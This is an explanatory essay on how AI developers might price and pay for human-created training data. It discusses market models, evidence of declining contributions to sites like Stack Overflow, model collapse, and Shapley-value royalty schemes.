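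When many newspapers report the same speech, the first report is valuable but the fiftieth adds almost nothing. In a very large group of equally similar creators, the value of a little more effort is roughly *k*/*h*², where *h* is each creator's effort and *k* depends on the size of the group and how similar its members are. The planner wants effort to rise until this value equals the creator's extra cost, so *k*/*h*² = *ch*. Extra effort costs the developer twice as much because it has to raise the price on everything it buys, so *k*/*h*² = 2*ch*. This halves *h*³, which leaves effort at about 0.79 of its best level.

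Original creators, at 0.5, fall further short. Dai and colleagues call this the *originality penalty*, although original work usually sells for more. In one of their examples, with *c* = 1, one creator has a β of 1 and the other, more of an imitator, has a β of 1.7. The best levels of effort are 0.245 and 0.020, but the market produces 0.162 and 0.036. Since price equals effort when *c* is 1, the more original creator earns over four times as much per unit. That creator still supplies only two-thirds of the best amount, while the imitator supplies nearly twice the best amount because the developer partly fills the gap with imitation.

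The penalty also has exceptions. If the imitator's β rises to 2.2, the ratios become 0.69 for the more original creator and 0.49 for the imitator, so the imitator now falls further short. Dai and colleagues exclude such nearly redundant creators from their general result.

In a January 2026 draft, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) mainly blamed the shortfall on the overlap between works, and held that more overlap made it worse. In the July version, the buyer's power causes the shortfall and overlap determines which creators bear most of it. Under the later explanation, a remedy has to deal with the buyer's power even where works have little in common.

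I would be cautious about applying the result to art. In this model, originality means avoiding mistakes that other people make, which suits advice about bread. Dai and colleagues allow the best answer to depend on taste, as with a bedtime story for a particular child. But they still treat convention only as error, even though many readers want some conventions, such as the detective catching the murderer.

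### The curse of precision

To study what happens over time, Dai and colleagues then divide creators into experts, whose work depends little on AI, and rank-and-file creators, who rely on AI tools more as the tools improve. The second group's work becomes more alike and carries the AI model's biases back into its training data, so each new piece is worth less to the developer. If the developer pays everyone the same price, that price falls, and experts with better-paid options may leave. An AI model's success can thus cut off the supply of work needed to train it, which Dai and colleagues call the *curse of precision*.

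Suppose there are nine rank-and-file creators for every expert, and the rank-and-file creators' work has become almost worthless for training. To get one useful unit worth €1, the developer has to buy ten, so it will pay at most 10 cents for each. It offers experts the same price, however scarce they become.

If all the experts leave, the AI model's precision (the accuracy of its answers) cannot rise above a ceiling, however much new work the others supply. The ceiling is the value of *K* that solves *K*(σ² + λ*K*)β² = 1, where σ² is the variance of the shared error and λ is the strength of the feedback from AI to creators. With σ² and β both 1, the ceiling is 1 when there is no feedback and about 0.62 when λ is 1. Researchers have already described "model collapse", in which AI models get worse by training on their own output, but here the problem arises even though people keep supplying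 fresh work.

This argument has some weak points. Dai and colleagues assume that better AI makes creators more alike, but do not measure the effect. They also assume that the developer cares only about immediate profit, whereas a patient one might pay to keep its experts. Most importantly, they acknowledge that experts would not leave if the developer could pay them more than everyone else. Developers already pay specialists for made-to-order work. The curse is therefore more plausible for bulk purchases of web material than for AI training as a whole.

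### An intermediary with a two-part tariff

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that holds the rights of many creators and negotiates for all of them. Charging the developer €1 per unit would bring the best level of effort, but as the table shows, it would leave the developer with no profit. If the intermediary added its running costs to the charge, the developer would lose money and refuse the deal.

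The intermediary therefore uses a *two-part tariff*, which combines a price per unit with a fixed sum. The unit price encourages the right amount of effort, and the fixed sum divides the gain. In the example, the two sides have €5 to share. If they bargain equally well and the intermediary costs nothing to run, each gets €2.50. The creator earns €10 for ten units, minus a fixed €2.50, which leaves €5 to cover the cost of the work and €2.50 as gain. With many creators, the intermediary would divide their share of the gain by contribution, using weights related to the Shapley value, which averages what a contributor adds.

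The creator's gain is now twice what it was in the ordinary market, and the developer's profit is the same. A developer that could go back to buying from creators one at a time would not accept a lower profit. The intermediary can demand more only if creators refuse side deals. Dai and colleagues do not explain in their model why creators would refuse, and instead assign a number to each side's bargaining power.

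They also assume that people can verify quality. They mention tests for computer code, scoring guides for graded answers and checks of experts' credentials, all of which suit made-to-order work. I know of no comparable test for a novel. Paying novelists for something easy to measure, such as length or vocabulary, would encourage them to produce more of it.

The intermediary also has to know every creator's costs, originality and other opportunities. If it asked creators how original they were, some would exaggerate. Existing sales to readers give it a starting point for prices, but Dai and colleagues warn that this guide would fail if AI training became the main market for new work. They offer the fully informed intermediary as a benchmark, not a finished policy.

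The managers of a real intermediary might prefer a larger budget, and publishers with big catalogues might push for a formula that rewards volume over originality. Dai and colleagues leave out such conflicts, but they note that an American version would probably need an exemption from competition law, because creators would be setting prices together. The exemption would risk giving the intermediary enough power to overcharge. Lutes warns that prices above what creators need to cover their costs, including the value of their time, restrict access for the public and for later creators.

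### When only the developer can test the data

Dai and colleagues assume that both sides can see how good a work is. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) assumes that only the developer can. A developer can train small AI models on samples of an archive and measure the improvement. Most newspapers and photo libraries lack the computers and skills to do the same. In the used-car market, the textbook case of hidden quality, the seller knows more than the buyer, but here the buyer knows more.

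If the developer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers just enough to cover the owner's cost of preparing and handing over the files, whether the archive is good or bad. Paying more for good archives would reveal which ones are good, and the developer has no reason to reveal that. The owner accepts because a deal at cost is no worse than no deal.

Owners do better if they can set their own prices, but they will sometimes misjudge what their archives are worth. Suppose half of all archives are worth €100,000 to the developer and half are worth €20,000, and each owner judges their archive's quality correctly 80% of the time. Each owner asks for the archive's expected value, which is €84,000 for an optimistic owner and €36,000 for a pessimistic one. The developer ignores the poor archives, which cost more than they are worth. It makes €16,000 on a good archive with an optimistic owner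 and €64,000 on one with a pessimistic owner. On average, one archive in ten is good but has a pessimistic owner, and the more owners there are, the more of these bargains the developer can find.

He and colleagues recommend independent certification so that owners can learn what their data is worth. In their analysis, the developer loses its advantage when owners set their own prices and know the quality exactly. But knowing the quality does not help an owner who faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because the developer still offers only the cost of the files. Certification would therefore mainly help owners who can refuse. The paper's assumption about testing makes the curse of precision less likely, because a developer that can recognise expert work can pay more for it.

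He and colleagues also find that good data is worth far more to a developer building an advanced AI model than to one building a weaker model. In their formula, solving a share *z* of all tasks takes (1 − *z*)^(−1/*b*) − 1 units of computing, where *b* is the quality of the data. If a developer replaces free data of quality 1 with data of quality 2, the computing needed falls from 1 unit to 0.41 for a model that solves half of all tasks, and from 99 units to 9 for one that solves 99%. The second saving is about 150 times as large. This could explain why bulk web text is cheap while some specialist material is expensive. But He and colleagues assume that a developer uses a single source throughout pretraining. Real developers mix many sources, so no single seller is likely to be as hard to replace as the formula implies.

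### What competition between developers would change

Neither group of economists models several developers bidding for the same data, although Jia and colleagues' survey of public deals includes several buyers. If two developers wanted the exclusive services of the creator in the table, they would bid the price up to €1 per unit. The creator would supply ten units and keep the full €5 gain. Competition could therefore fix much of the problem for commissioned work without any intermediary, because a creator's time is rival, meaning that a day an illustrator spends drawing for one company cannot also be spent drawing for another.

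A finished work is different because several developers can license it at once. When Shutterstock licenses the heron to OpenAI, Google can still license it, so Google doesn't need to outbid OpenAI. More developers mean more licence fees, but each fee can stay low. A seller could start a bidding war by offering an exclusive licence, but this would keep the work from every other developer, including start-ups that could not afford to bid. The winning bidder would be paying for the hoarding that Jones and Tonetti describe.

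Nonrivalry also complicates paying for new work. Suppose two developers would each gain €1 from every unit of a creator's effort. Each unit is worth €2 in total, so the best level of effort is now 20 units, but an exclusive sale to one developer would lead the creator to supply only 10. If the creator plans to sell to both, each developer would rather let the other pay for the effort and then buy a cheap licence to the result.

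Competition may not last, either. He and colleagues argue that AI markets tend towards a single winner, since people who know less than either of two AI models will all choose the one that offers more capability for its price. A developer with a small lead can therefore undercut its rival and take the whole market. This argument is probably too strong, because customers also care about privacy, style and how well a product fits their other software. But even if a few rivals lasted, competition between them would do little for the sourdough expert, whose answer is already online next to two hundred others like it.

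## Where human work is scarce and where it can be replaced

A developer that loses one of two hundred answers about sourdough can use the other 199, but some sources would be harder to replace. Here, the *scarcity* of a source means the loss a developer would suffer without it, after switching to the best substitute.

Suppose a medical chatbot earns €10 million a year, partly thanks to one hospital's notes. Without the notes, the developer could pay doctors €500,000 a year to write similar material, and the slightly worse chatbot would earn €9 million. The notes' scarcity value is then €1.5 million a year (€1 million in lost earnings plus €500,000 for the doctors), which is the most the developer would pay for them.

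Human work can be scarce even when data is plentiful. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, Trask and Strahm argue that the data exists but AI companies lack access to it. By their figures, the largest known training set is about 180 terabytes, while the world has digitised around 180 zettabytes, a billion times as much. But that total includes bank transactions and factory sensor readings, which could not replace a newspaper's report of last night's vote.

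Scarcity is also different from quality. An excellent encyclopedia isn't scarce if anyone can download it, while a poor-quality recording of an interview with one of a language's last speakers may have no substitute.

### Who can withhold what

| Kind of work | Who can withhold it | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Old web text | Hardly anyone, once developers have copies | Other pages on the same subject, or rewritten versions |
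| Fresh news | Each publisher, for its own reports | Another outlet's report of the same facts |
| Specialist expertise | The specialist, until it is written down | Other specialists; automatic checks in maths and coding |
| Minority-language text | A few publishers, broadcasters and archives | Machine translation, or paid speakers |
| Recordings of performers | Usually the label or studio for old recordings, the performer for new ones | Other performers or synthetic voices, unless customers want a particular person |

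News is scarce only if many publishers withhold it from AI companies together, and withholding it hurts them. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) estimates that publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost traffic overall.

Minority-language text is hard to replace, because a translation carries over facts and habits from the original language. Models also perform much worse in languages with little training text. Yet developers may not pay much for such text, even if it matters greatly to the language's speakers. If those speakers would bring in only €200,000 a year in subscriptions, a developer will not pay €1 million to serve them well.

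How easily a performer can be replaced depends largely on the product. A developer training a model to understand speech can record almost anyone, so it loses little if one actor refuses, but a company that wants to sell songs in a famous singer's voice has no substitute for that singer.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, is the usual example of AI reducing the supply of human work it trains on. Questions fell from 1,336,266 in 2022 to 108,981 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The site received 1,442 questions in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in its peak month, March 2014.

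Stack Overflow's yearly question count had already fallen by nearly two-fifths since 2016 when ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike and new rules on AI content in 2023 make it hard to attribute the later fall to AI alone. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with other sites, and estimated a 16% drop in weekly posts.

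The decline of a smaller sister site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain shows a similar mix of causes. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But the experts were already leaving before chatbots arrived. The most established users' share of accepted answers dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022.

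The questions still being posted on Stack Overflow are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and used an AI model to grade the difficulty of a sample. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%, while the share of basic ones fell from about a third to under 7%. Topics with few earlier posts also came to make up a larger share of questions.

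Han and colleagues conclude that complex, less common knowledge persists. Its share of questions has held up, but the number of such questions has probably fallen. If the paper's percentages apply to the whole site, there were about 200,000 advanced questions in 2022 and fewer than 60,000 in 2025.

Posts in Reddit's advice communities, by contrast, rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to posts in its hobby communities after ChatGPT's release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 advice communities with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same test at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found that posting trends had often diverged by as much as other studies had attributed to AI. Their main comparison covers only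 ChatGPT's first six months, when fewer people used it.

Even if the fall in questions is real, it may not hurt AI developers. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, the public loses a post, but the chatbot's developer may gain a private substitute in the form of a record of the question and whether the answer worked. These records are least useful for new tools, because models have not yet been trained on examples of their use. Questions tagged with OpenAI's programming interface, for example, grew from 0.008% to 0.150% of the total in Han and colleagues' data.

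### Fewer visits from Google

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that usually appear at the top of search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of these summaries with a browser extension that could remove them without leaving a gap. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 American Chrome users and followed each for up to two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, hid the summaries from 374, and sent the other 295 to Google's chatbot-style AI Mode.

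The main comparison covers 70,132 searches by the first two groups. When Google produced a summary, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had hidden it. People clicked on no ordinary results in 72% of searches with the summary and 54% without it. In an updated analysis, Agarwal and Sen estimated that the summaries reduced clicks by 39.8%. Only about 8% of all clicks were on links inside the summaries. Hiding the summaries did not make people less satisfied with their searches.

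The 39.8% figure applies only to searches that produce a summary, which were about 42% of the total. Across all searches, the first set of figures implies a loss of about 16% of clicks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey with roughly similar results, in which premium publishers reported a median fall of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025.

Agarwal and Sen assigned people to the groups at random, so their result is much stronger evidence of cause than the Stack Overflow counts. But they measured visits, not the number of articles published. A drop in visits may close a free site that depends on advertising but have little effect on a newspaper funded by subscriptions. AI could therefore make new reporting scarcer by reducing visits, but the experiment doesn't show that it has.

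### When models learn from other models

If human work became scarcer, developers could try training on text written by AI models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* how this can lead to model collapse, with each model worse than the last. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. *Perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts real text badly, rose from 20 to 28. When each round kept a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

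Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one sentence out of 10,000 and a model writes 5,000 sentences, the fact will probably be missing from them, and a model trained only on those sentences cannot learn it.

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, work out how much fresh human text prevents it in a simplified language model. Let *R*₀ be the first model's error and α the share of fresh human text in each new round of training. If every round uses the same large amount of text, the error settles at about

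*R*₀ / (1 − (1 − α)²).

The error ends up a third higher than it started if half the training text is fresh human writing, and more than five times as high if only a tenth is. But if the total amount of text keeps growing and the fresh share stays above some minimum, the error shrinks towards zero. Reusing old human text does not bring this improvement.

Researchers disagree about how serious the danger of model collapse is. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of which conflict, and argues that people have oversimplified the threat.

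Model collapse is mainly a risk for a developer that scrapes new web pages without checking who or what wrote them. A simple precaution is to use old pages. The rewriting experiment described below, for example, used only web documents from before 2023 to limit the amount of AI-written text. The risk of collapse therefore makes old human text more useful, but developers already have copies of much of it, so creators are more likely to gain from selling new work that they can prove a person made.

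### Getting more out of existing text

A developer short of good text can train on the same text several times. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried one to seven passes over collections of mathematics, code, Wikipedia articles and medical text, mixed with ordinary web pages. About five passes worked best for mathematics, and fewer for the others. With more passes than that, the models began to overfit, learning the quirks of particular documents. Adding new mathematical text still reduced the error, so repetition did not make new material worthless.

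Another option is to have a model rewrite each document, for instance by turning a web page about bread into a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text, had it rewrite that text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and rewritten text. At every model size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, training on the mixture gave better results than the best they got from the original text alone.

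This is good evidence that developers need less human text than they once did. But the rewriting model was also trained on 1,000 examples from a stronger model, and rewriting helped less when the original text was better. Rewriting also cannot add information about an event that happened yesterday or a technique that nobody has written down.

The case for replacing human work is strongest for tasks whose results a computer can check. A model can write a hundred versions of a program, software tests them all, and training reinforces whatever produced the versions that passed. The same method works for mathematics problems with known answers. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites research in which models keep improving on synthetic data if such a check is available.

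This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, now follows pretraining as a second stage. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two. The speedup roughly coincided with developers' turn to reinforcement learning. People still have to set many of the problems and write the tests, and developers cannot use a test to determine whether the ending of a novel is moving.

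In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed a large part of recent gains in AI ability to better algorithms, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). More efficient training lets a model reach a higher level with the same or less computing power. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because it usually includes gains from better data. Some of the progress credited to algorithms may therefore come from people whom developers paid to write or select training material.

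### Work made to order

Developers and their intermediaries hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write difficult problems, exemplary answers and grading guides. Mercor, one intermediary, said in 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. At that rate, the $2,500 a HarperCollins author receives for licensing a whole book would buy about 29 hours of work.

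The price of human work reflects scarcity more than literary or scientific merit. A cardiologist can insist on being paid to explain an unusual scan because few other people could explain it. Trask and Strahm say this market brings only incremental improvements at significant cost.

Specialists who produce AI training data rarely keep much beyond their fee. In the United States, freelancers generally own the copyright in what they write until they sign it away, but buyers usually require them to do so because otherwise a cardiologist, for example, could sell the same explanation to a competitor. Copyright would not protect some of the work anyway, such as a score of seven out of ten for a chatbot's answer.

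### A copy on file and a drawing not yet made

The developer already has a file of the illustrator's heron drawing, so it can train on the drawing even if the illustrator refuses permission, risking only a lawsuit. If it expects a 5% chance of having to pay €1,000, it will offer at most €50 for a licence, even if the drawing is worth far more to it.

Now suppose the developer needs a new set of heron drawings with every joint labelled, worth €400 to it. The drawings don't exist yet, so the illustrator can refuse to start work until the two sides agree a price. New work gives a seller the most bargaining power when few other people could make it. Here the price could be as high as €400, but it cannot go above €150 if another illustrator would do the job equally well for that amount.

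Stack Overflow and Reddit differ in the same way. Anyone can reuse Stack Overflow's archive under certain licence conditions, and the site has few new questions to sell. Reddit still receives a steady supply of posts and can threaten to cut buyers off from them. PPC Land reports that Reddit made $36 million from data licensing in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising.

Any advantage from new work ends once the buyer has a copy of that too. The cardiologist will be paid again next year only if the model still gets some new cases wrong.

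## How much a work contributes to a model

A cardiologist who hasn't written anything yet can refuse to write until a developer offers more. Anyone paying for works that a developer has already used needs another way to set the amounts. One obvious way is to base each payment on how much the work added to the model. Because works overlap, that contribution depends on which other works the developer already had.

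### Dividing 100 between three sources

The *leave-one-out value* of a source is how much a model's value would fall if the developer retrained it without that source. If *v*(*S*) is the value of a model trained on a set of sources *S*, and *N* is the full set, the leave-one-out value of source *i* is *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

Suppose A and B are websites with nearly identical bread recipes, and C is an archive of oven manuals. A model trained only on A, only on B, or on both is worth 60. C adds 40 whatever else the developer uses, so a model trained on all three is worth 100.

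Suppose a model worth 100 is trained on two recipe sites, A and B, that cover the same recipes, and a third source, C. Removing either recipe site alone doesn't lower the model's value, so each has a leave-one-out value of zero, while C's is 40. A developer who paid by leave-one-out value would pay 40 in total. The recipe sites would get nothing, although removing both would lower the model's value by 60.

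The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, has the sources join one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| **Average** | **30** | **30** | **40** |

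With *n* sources, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of sources in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the sources in *S* join before *i*. For A, the terms are 20 for the empty set, 0 for B alone, 10 for C alone, and 0 for B and C together, which add up to 30.

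*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) lists the properties that make the Shapley value attractive. The payments add up to the full value, sources that contribute equally get equal pay, and a source that never adds anything gets nothing. Leave-one-out payments can add up to more or less than the full value. Suppose code and mathematics are worth 20 each alone but 60 together. Removing either one lowers the value by 40, so leave-one-out would pay out 80 for a model worth 60. The Shapley value gives each of them 30.

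### Why most web text would earn almost nothing

Most web pages are like A and B, but with far more than one substitute. According to *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026), the standard *scaling laws*, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing, imply diminishing returns to data in general and treat every piece of data as equally useful.

Suppose a €1 billion model was trained on a billion equally useful pages, and doubling the data would raise its value by 7%. The model's value then grows roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.1. Removing one page lowers the value by about 10 cents, so leave-one-out payments to all the owners would total about €100 million.

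If the pages split the whole value by the Shapley rule, each would get €1, but nothing would be left for chips and engineers. The formula can also count the developer as a contributor, without whom the pages produce no model. The developer then adds about 91% of the value, averaged over all the points at which it might join, and each page gets about 9 cents. Who counts as a contributor therefore matters more here than which of the two rules is used.

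### Estimating influence without retraining

Nobody can retrain a large model a billion times to measure each page's effect, so researchers estimate influence from *gradients*. A gradient is the list of small changes to a model's weights that would make it better at predicting a particular passage. If the gradient for a training passage resembles the gradient for a given output, the passage probably helped produce that output. More elaborate methods also account for how a passage's effect changes as training continues.

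These estimates now take much less computation. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that ran three estimation methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four high-end chips. But each speed test covered only 512 passages of 512 tokens each, and a training set of 10 trillion tokens would contain about 20 billion passages of that length.

The tests of accuracy were smaller still. Liu and colleagues trained three existing models further on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. On the smallest model, GPT-2, the best estimates ranked the passages much as the measured effects of removing them did, with a correlation of 0.845. A ranking isn't enough to set royalties, though, because it doesn't show whether the first passage deserves twice as much as the second or fifty times as much.

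Tracing a model's behaviour to individual sources may also be misleading. *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends* (Vincent and Hecht, 2023) cites an Anthropic study that found a few highly influential passages but concluded that the behaviour it examined came from many training examples together. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. A fund meant to encourage useful new work could therefore end up paying for more of what the model has already learned.

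### A royalty for each picture

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed an early royalty scheme based on the Shapley value. For a picture that a customer buys, it works like this:

1. The developer trains a model on every combination of copyright owners' works, and one on public-domain material only.
2. It calculates how likely each model is to produce the customer's picture. The value of a combination is the logarithm of how much likelier the picture is than under the public-domain model. If the heron illustrator's drawings make it eight times as likely, they add three bits, because 2³ = 8.
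3. The Shapley formula divides the total between the owners, and negative results count as zero.
4. Each owner receives a corresponding share of the money that the developer sets aside for royalties.

Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. When the model imitated one of the four, that painter received the largest share. In a test with text, the formula gave a collection of medical abstracts the most credit for a medical abstract. It gave a negative value to European Parliament proceedings, many of which are not in English.

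When a picture drew on none of the four painters, the formula gave them nearly equal shares. That is a reasonable way to divide a fixed sum, but the shares always add up to 100%, so the formula doesn't reduce the total royalty when the copyrighted works were of little use.

Owners can also increase their payment by duplicating their work. If the owner of recipe site A republishes the recipes on a second site under another name, three sources split the 60 equally, and A's owner collects 40 instead of 30. Wang and colleagues assume that owners are honest and leave such manipulation to later research.

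The other obstacle is the amount of computing required. The number of models doubles with each owner, so calculating shares for four painters takes 16 models, and for twenty owners more than a million. Wang and colleagues thought the scheme would work best with a handful of owners, and suggested calculating shares for only a sample of sales. According to the Cato Institute, US copyright royalty judges have used the Shapley value with similarly few parties, to divide a remaining $1 million between two claimants. The institute objects that the judges had promised to follow market value and could have looked at comparable markets instead.

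A newer method, In-Run Data Shapley, estimates contributions during a single training run, without training extra models. The law professor Sag still sees no reliable way to trace which works influenced an output. He expects a collecting body for language models to pay large rightsholders and almost nobody else. His doubt about tracing fits the evidence on individual authors, but it is too pessimistic about a dozen large archives, whose effects are big enough to measure.

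### Paying when an AI agent uses a source

Retrieval is an easier case, because an answer may be based on only ten pages. Patel and colleagues have a language model break the answer into key points and score how well each page supports each point. The best page sets the value of a point, and weaker pages share credit only up to their own scores. If recipe site A scores 1 and site B scores 0.5 on a point worth 60, B's score covers half the value, so they split that 30 equally and A takes the other 30. A gets 45 in total and B gets 15. This shortcut used less than 7% of the computing needed for the full calculation and gave broadly similar rankings.

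In May 2026, Parallel, a company that supplies web access to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for users), launched a commercial platform called Index. Index estimates the Shapley value of each source an agent uses. A source earns more if it is hard to replace or if the agent's task is valuable (Parallel, 2026).

*Fortune* (2026), itself a member, reported that the first partners included *The Atlantic*, the data company PitchBook and several independent newsletter writers. At first, Index covers only agents that use Parallel's own tools. It also pays only for fetched pages, so a novelist whose books helped train a model to write dialogue gets nothing unless an agent fetches one of them.

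A bigger concern is that Parallel both measures the contributions and pays for them. Google's pilot scheme has the same weakness. According to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, Google has been paying roughly 100 publishers when their material contributes to its AI answers. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) found that publishers see a monthly sum but no explanation of how Google calculated it. Without the underlying records, a publisher can't tell whether a low payment reflects a small contribution or an underestimate.

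### Pricing by mixture and scaling law

Weyl, one of the economists behind the data-labour proposal, has since suggested a way to avoid tracing. In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, Weyl and Castro Fernandez argue that developers already produce the two sets of figures required. The *data mixture*, the proportions in which a developer blends different kinds of material, gives the relative value of each kind. Scaling laws, combined with economic theory, give data's share of the model's total value. Weyl and Castro Fernandez add that documents from a lawsuit against Anthropic show that people in the industry have known of low-cost methods since at least 2021.

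One common way to turn a scaling law into a share is to pay each input for what a little more of it would add. In the example of the €1 billion model, 1% more data raises the value by about 0.1%, so data's share is a tenth, or €100 million. That is the same total as under leave-one-out. The mixture then divides it:

| Kind of source | Share of mixture | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 60% | €60 million |
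| Code | 25% | €25 million |
| Books | 10% | €10 million |
| News | 5% | €5 million |

If the developer has chosen the mixture of training sources well, a source's share of the passages shown to the model is a fair guide to its share of the payment. Swapping a little web text for a little news would then no longer improve the model, so one more passage of either is worth about the same. By this measure, a news story shown to the model four times earns four times as much per word as a forum post shown once.

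But this reasoning values every passage of a kind at what the last one added, and the first may have added far more. It also works poorly when kinds of data interact. Adding code improves a model's mathematical reasoning, for example, while some other combinations make a model worse. In the case above, code and mathematics are worth 20 each alone and 60 together. If the mixture is 80% code because code is more plentiful, code is credited with 48 and mathematics with 12, although the two contribute equally.

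The method in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that the best mixture also depends on what the developer wants the model to do. A developer that cares mostly about programming will use fewer novels, so novelists' pay will fall even if readers value their books as much as before. Setting data's overall share raises a similar problem, because scaling laws predict how well a model performs on a test, and somebody still has to work out what customers would pay for the improvement.

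Outsiders usually cannot check the mixture of training data, because developers rarely publish it. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from a model's weights. The estimates for each category were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for a small model called BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. These tests covered only further training on 5,000 examples, and the researchers had the original model and samples of each category, so the results don't show that the method could audit a frontier model.

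Developers could be required to disclose their data mixtures, but if payments depended on those figures, developers would have a reason to distort them. A developer might have a model rewrite news stories and count the result as synthetic text. It might also use less of a category that had become expensive.

Even if a developer reports its training mixture honestly, the mixture only determines the payment for a category of works, not for each author. If 200,000 books share the €10 million, the average is €50 a book, a small fraction of what HarperCollins authors receive. The scheme needs a second rule to decide whether a prize-winning history earns more than a little-read thriller.

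### Equal, usage-based and quality-weighted payment

Suppose a fund has €1,000 to divide among three sources. A chatbot fetches the sourdough answer 800 times, a local news report 150 times and a cardiologist's article 50 times. The sourdough answer is easy to replace, so a panel gives each fetch of it a quality weight of 0.25. Each fetch of the news report gets a weight of 2, and each fetch of the cardiologist's article gets 10.

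| Source | Equal | By usage | By usage and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourdough answer | €333 | €800 | €200 |
| Local news report | €333 | €150 | €300 |
| Cardiologist's article | €333 | €50 | €500 |

Equal payment costs little to administer and is hard to manipulate through the scores. Vincent and Hecht note that it also comes close to the Shapley value when no single item has much effect on the model. But a fund that pays the same for every post encourages spam. Paying per person avoids some of that spam, though the fund must then check who is a real contributor.

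Usage is easy to count, at least for retrieval, but people disagree about what to count. Some companies charge AI crawlers for each page they fetch, starting at $0.001 a page (Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*). A million fetches at that price would bring in $1,000.

Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, switched in July 2026 to paying only when a page contributes to an answer. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, cites research in which only about 15% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its answers. If that rate applied to Cloudflare's scheme, publishers would have to charge almost seven times as much per use as per fetch to earn the same amount. Pachal also points out that uncited pages can still shape an answer.

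Quality weights can reward the cardiologist, but whoever sets them largely decides the outcome. Vincent and Hecht show how much seemingly technical choices matter by training simple models on artificial data and measuring what each data point added to accuracy. The most helpful point was worth 7.34 when they gave most weight to additions to small datasets, but the highest value was 0.7 when they favoured additions to larger ones.

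A rule that seems fair can also be a poor way to attract new contributions. Suppose A, B and C must each spend 20 to take part, and the fund has 100 to give out. Under the Shapley rule, the two recipe sites, A and B, receive 30 each and both join, although one would be enough. If the fund instead pays each contributor only for what it adds to the work already included, one recipe site drops out, the other gets 60 and C gets 40. The model is just as good and the contributors spend 40 in total instead of 60, but which recipe site gets the money depends on luck.

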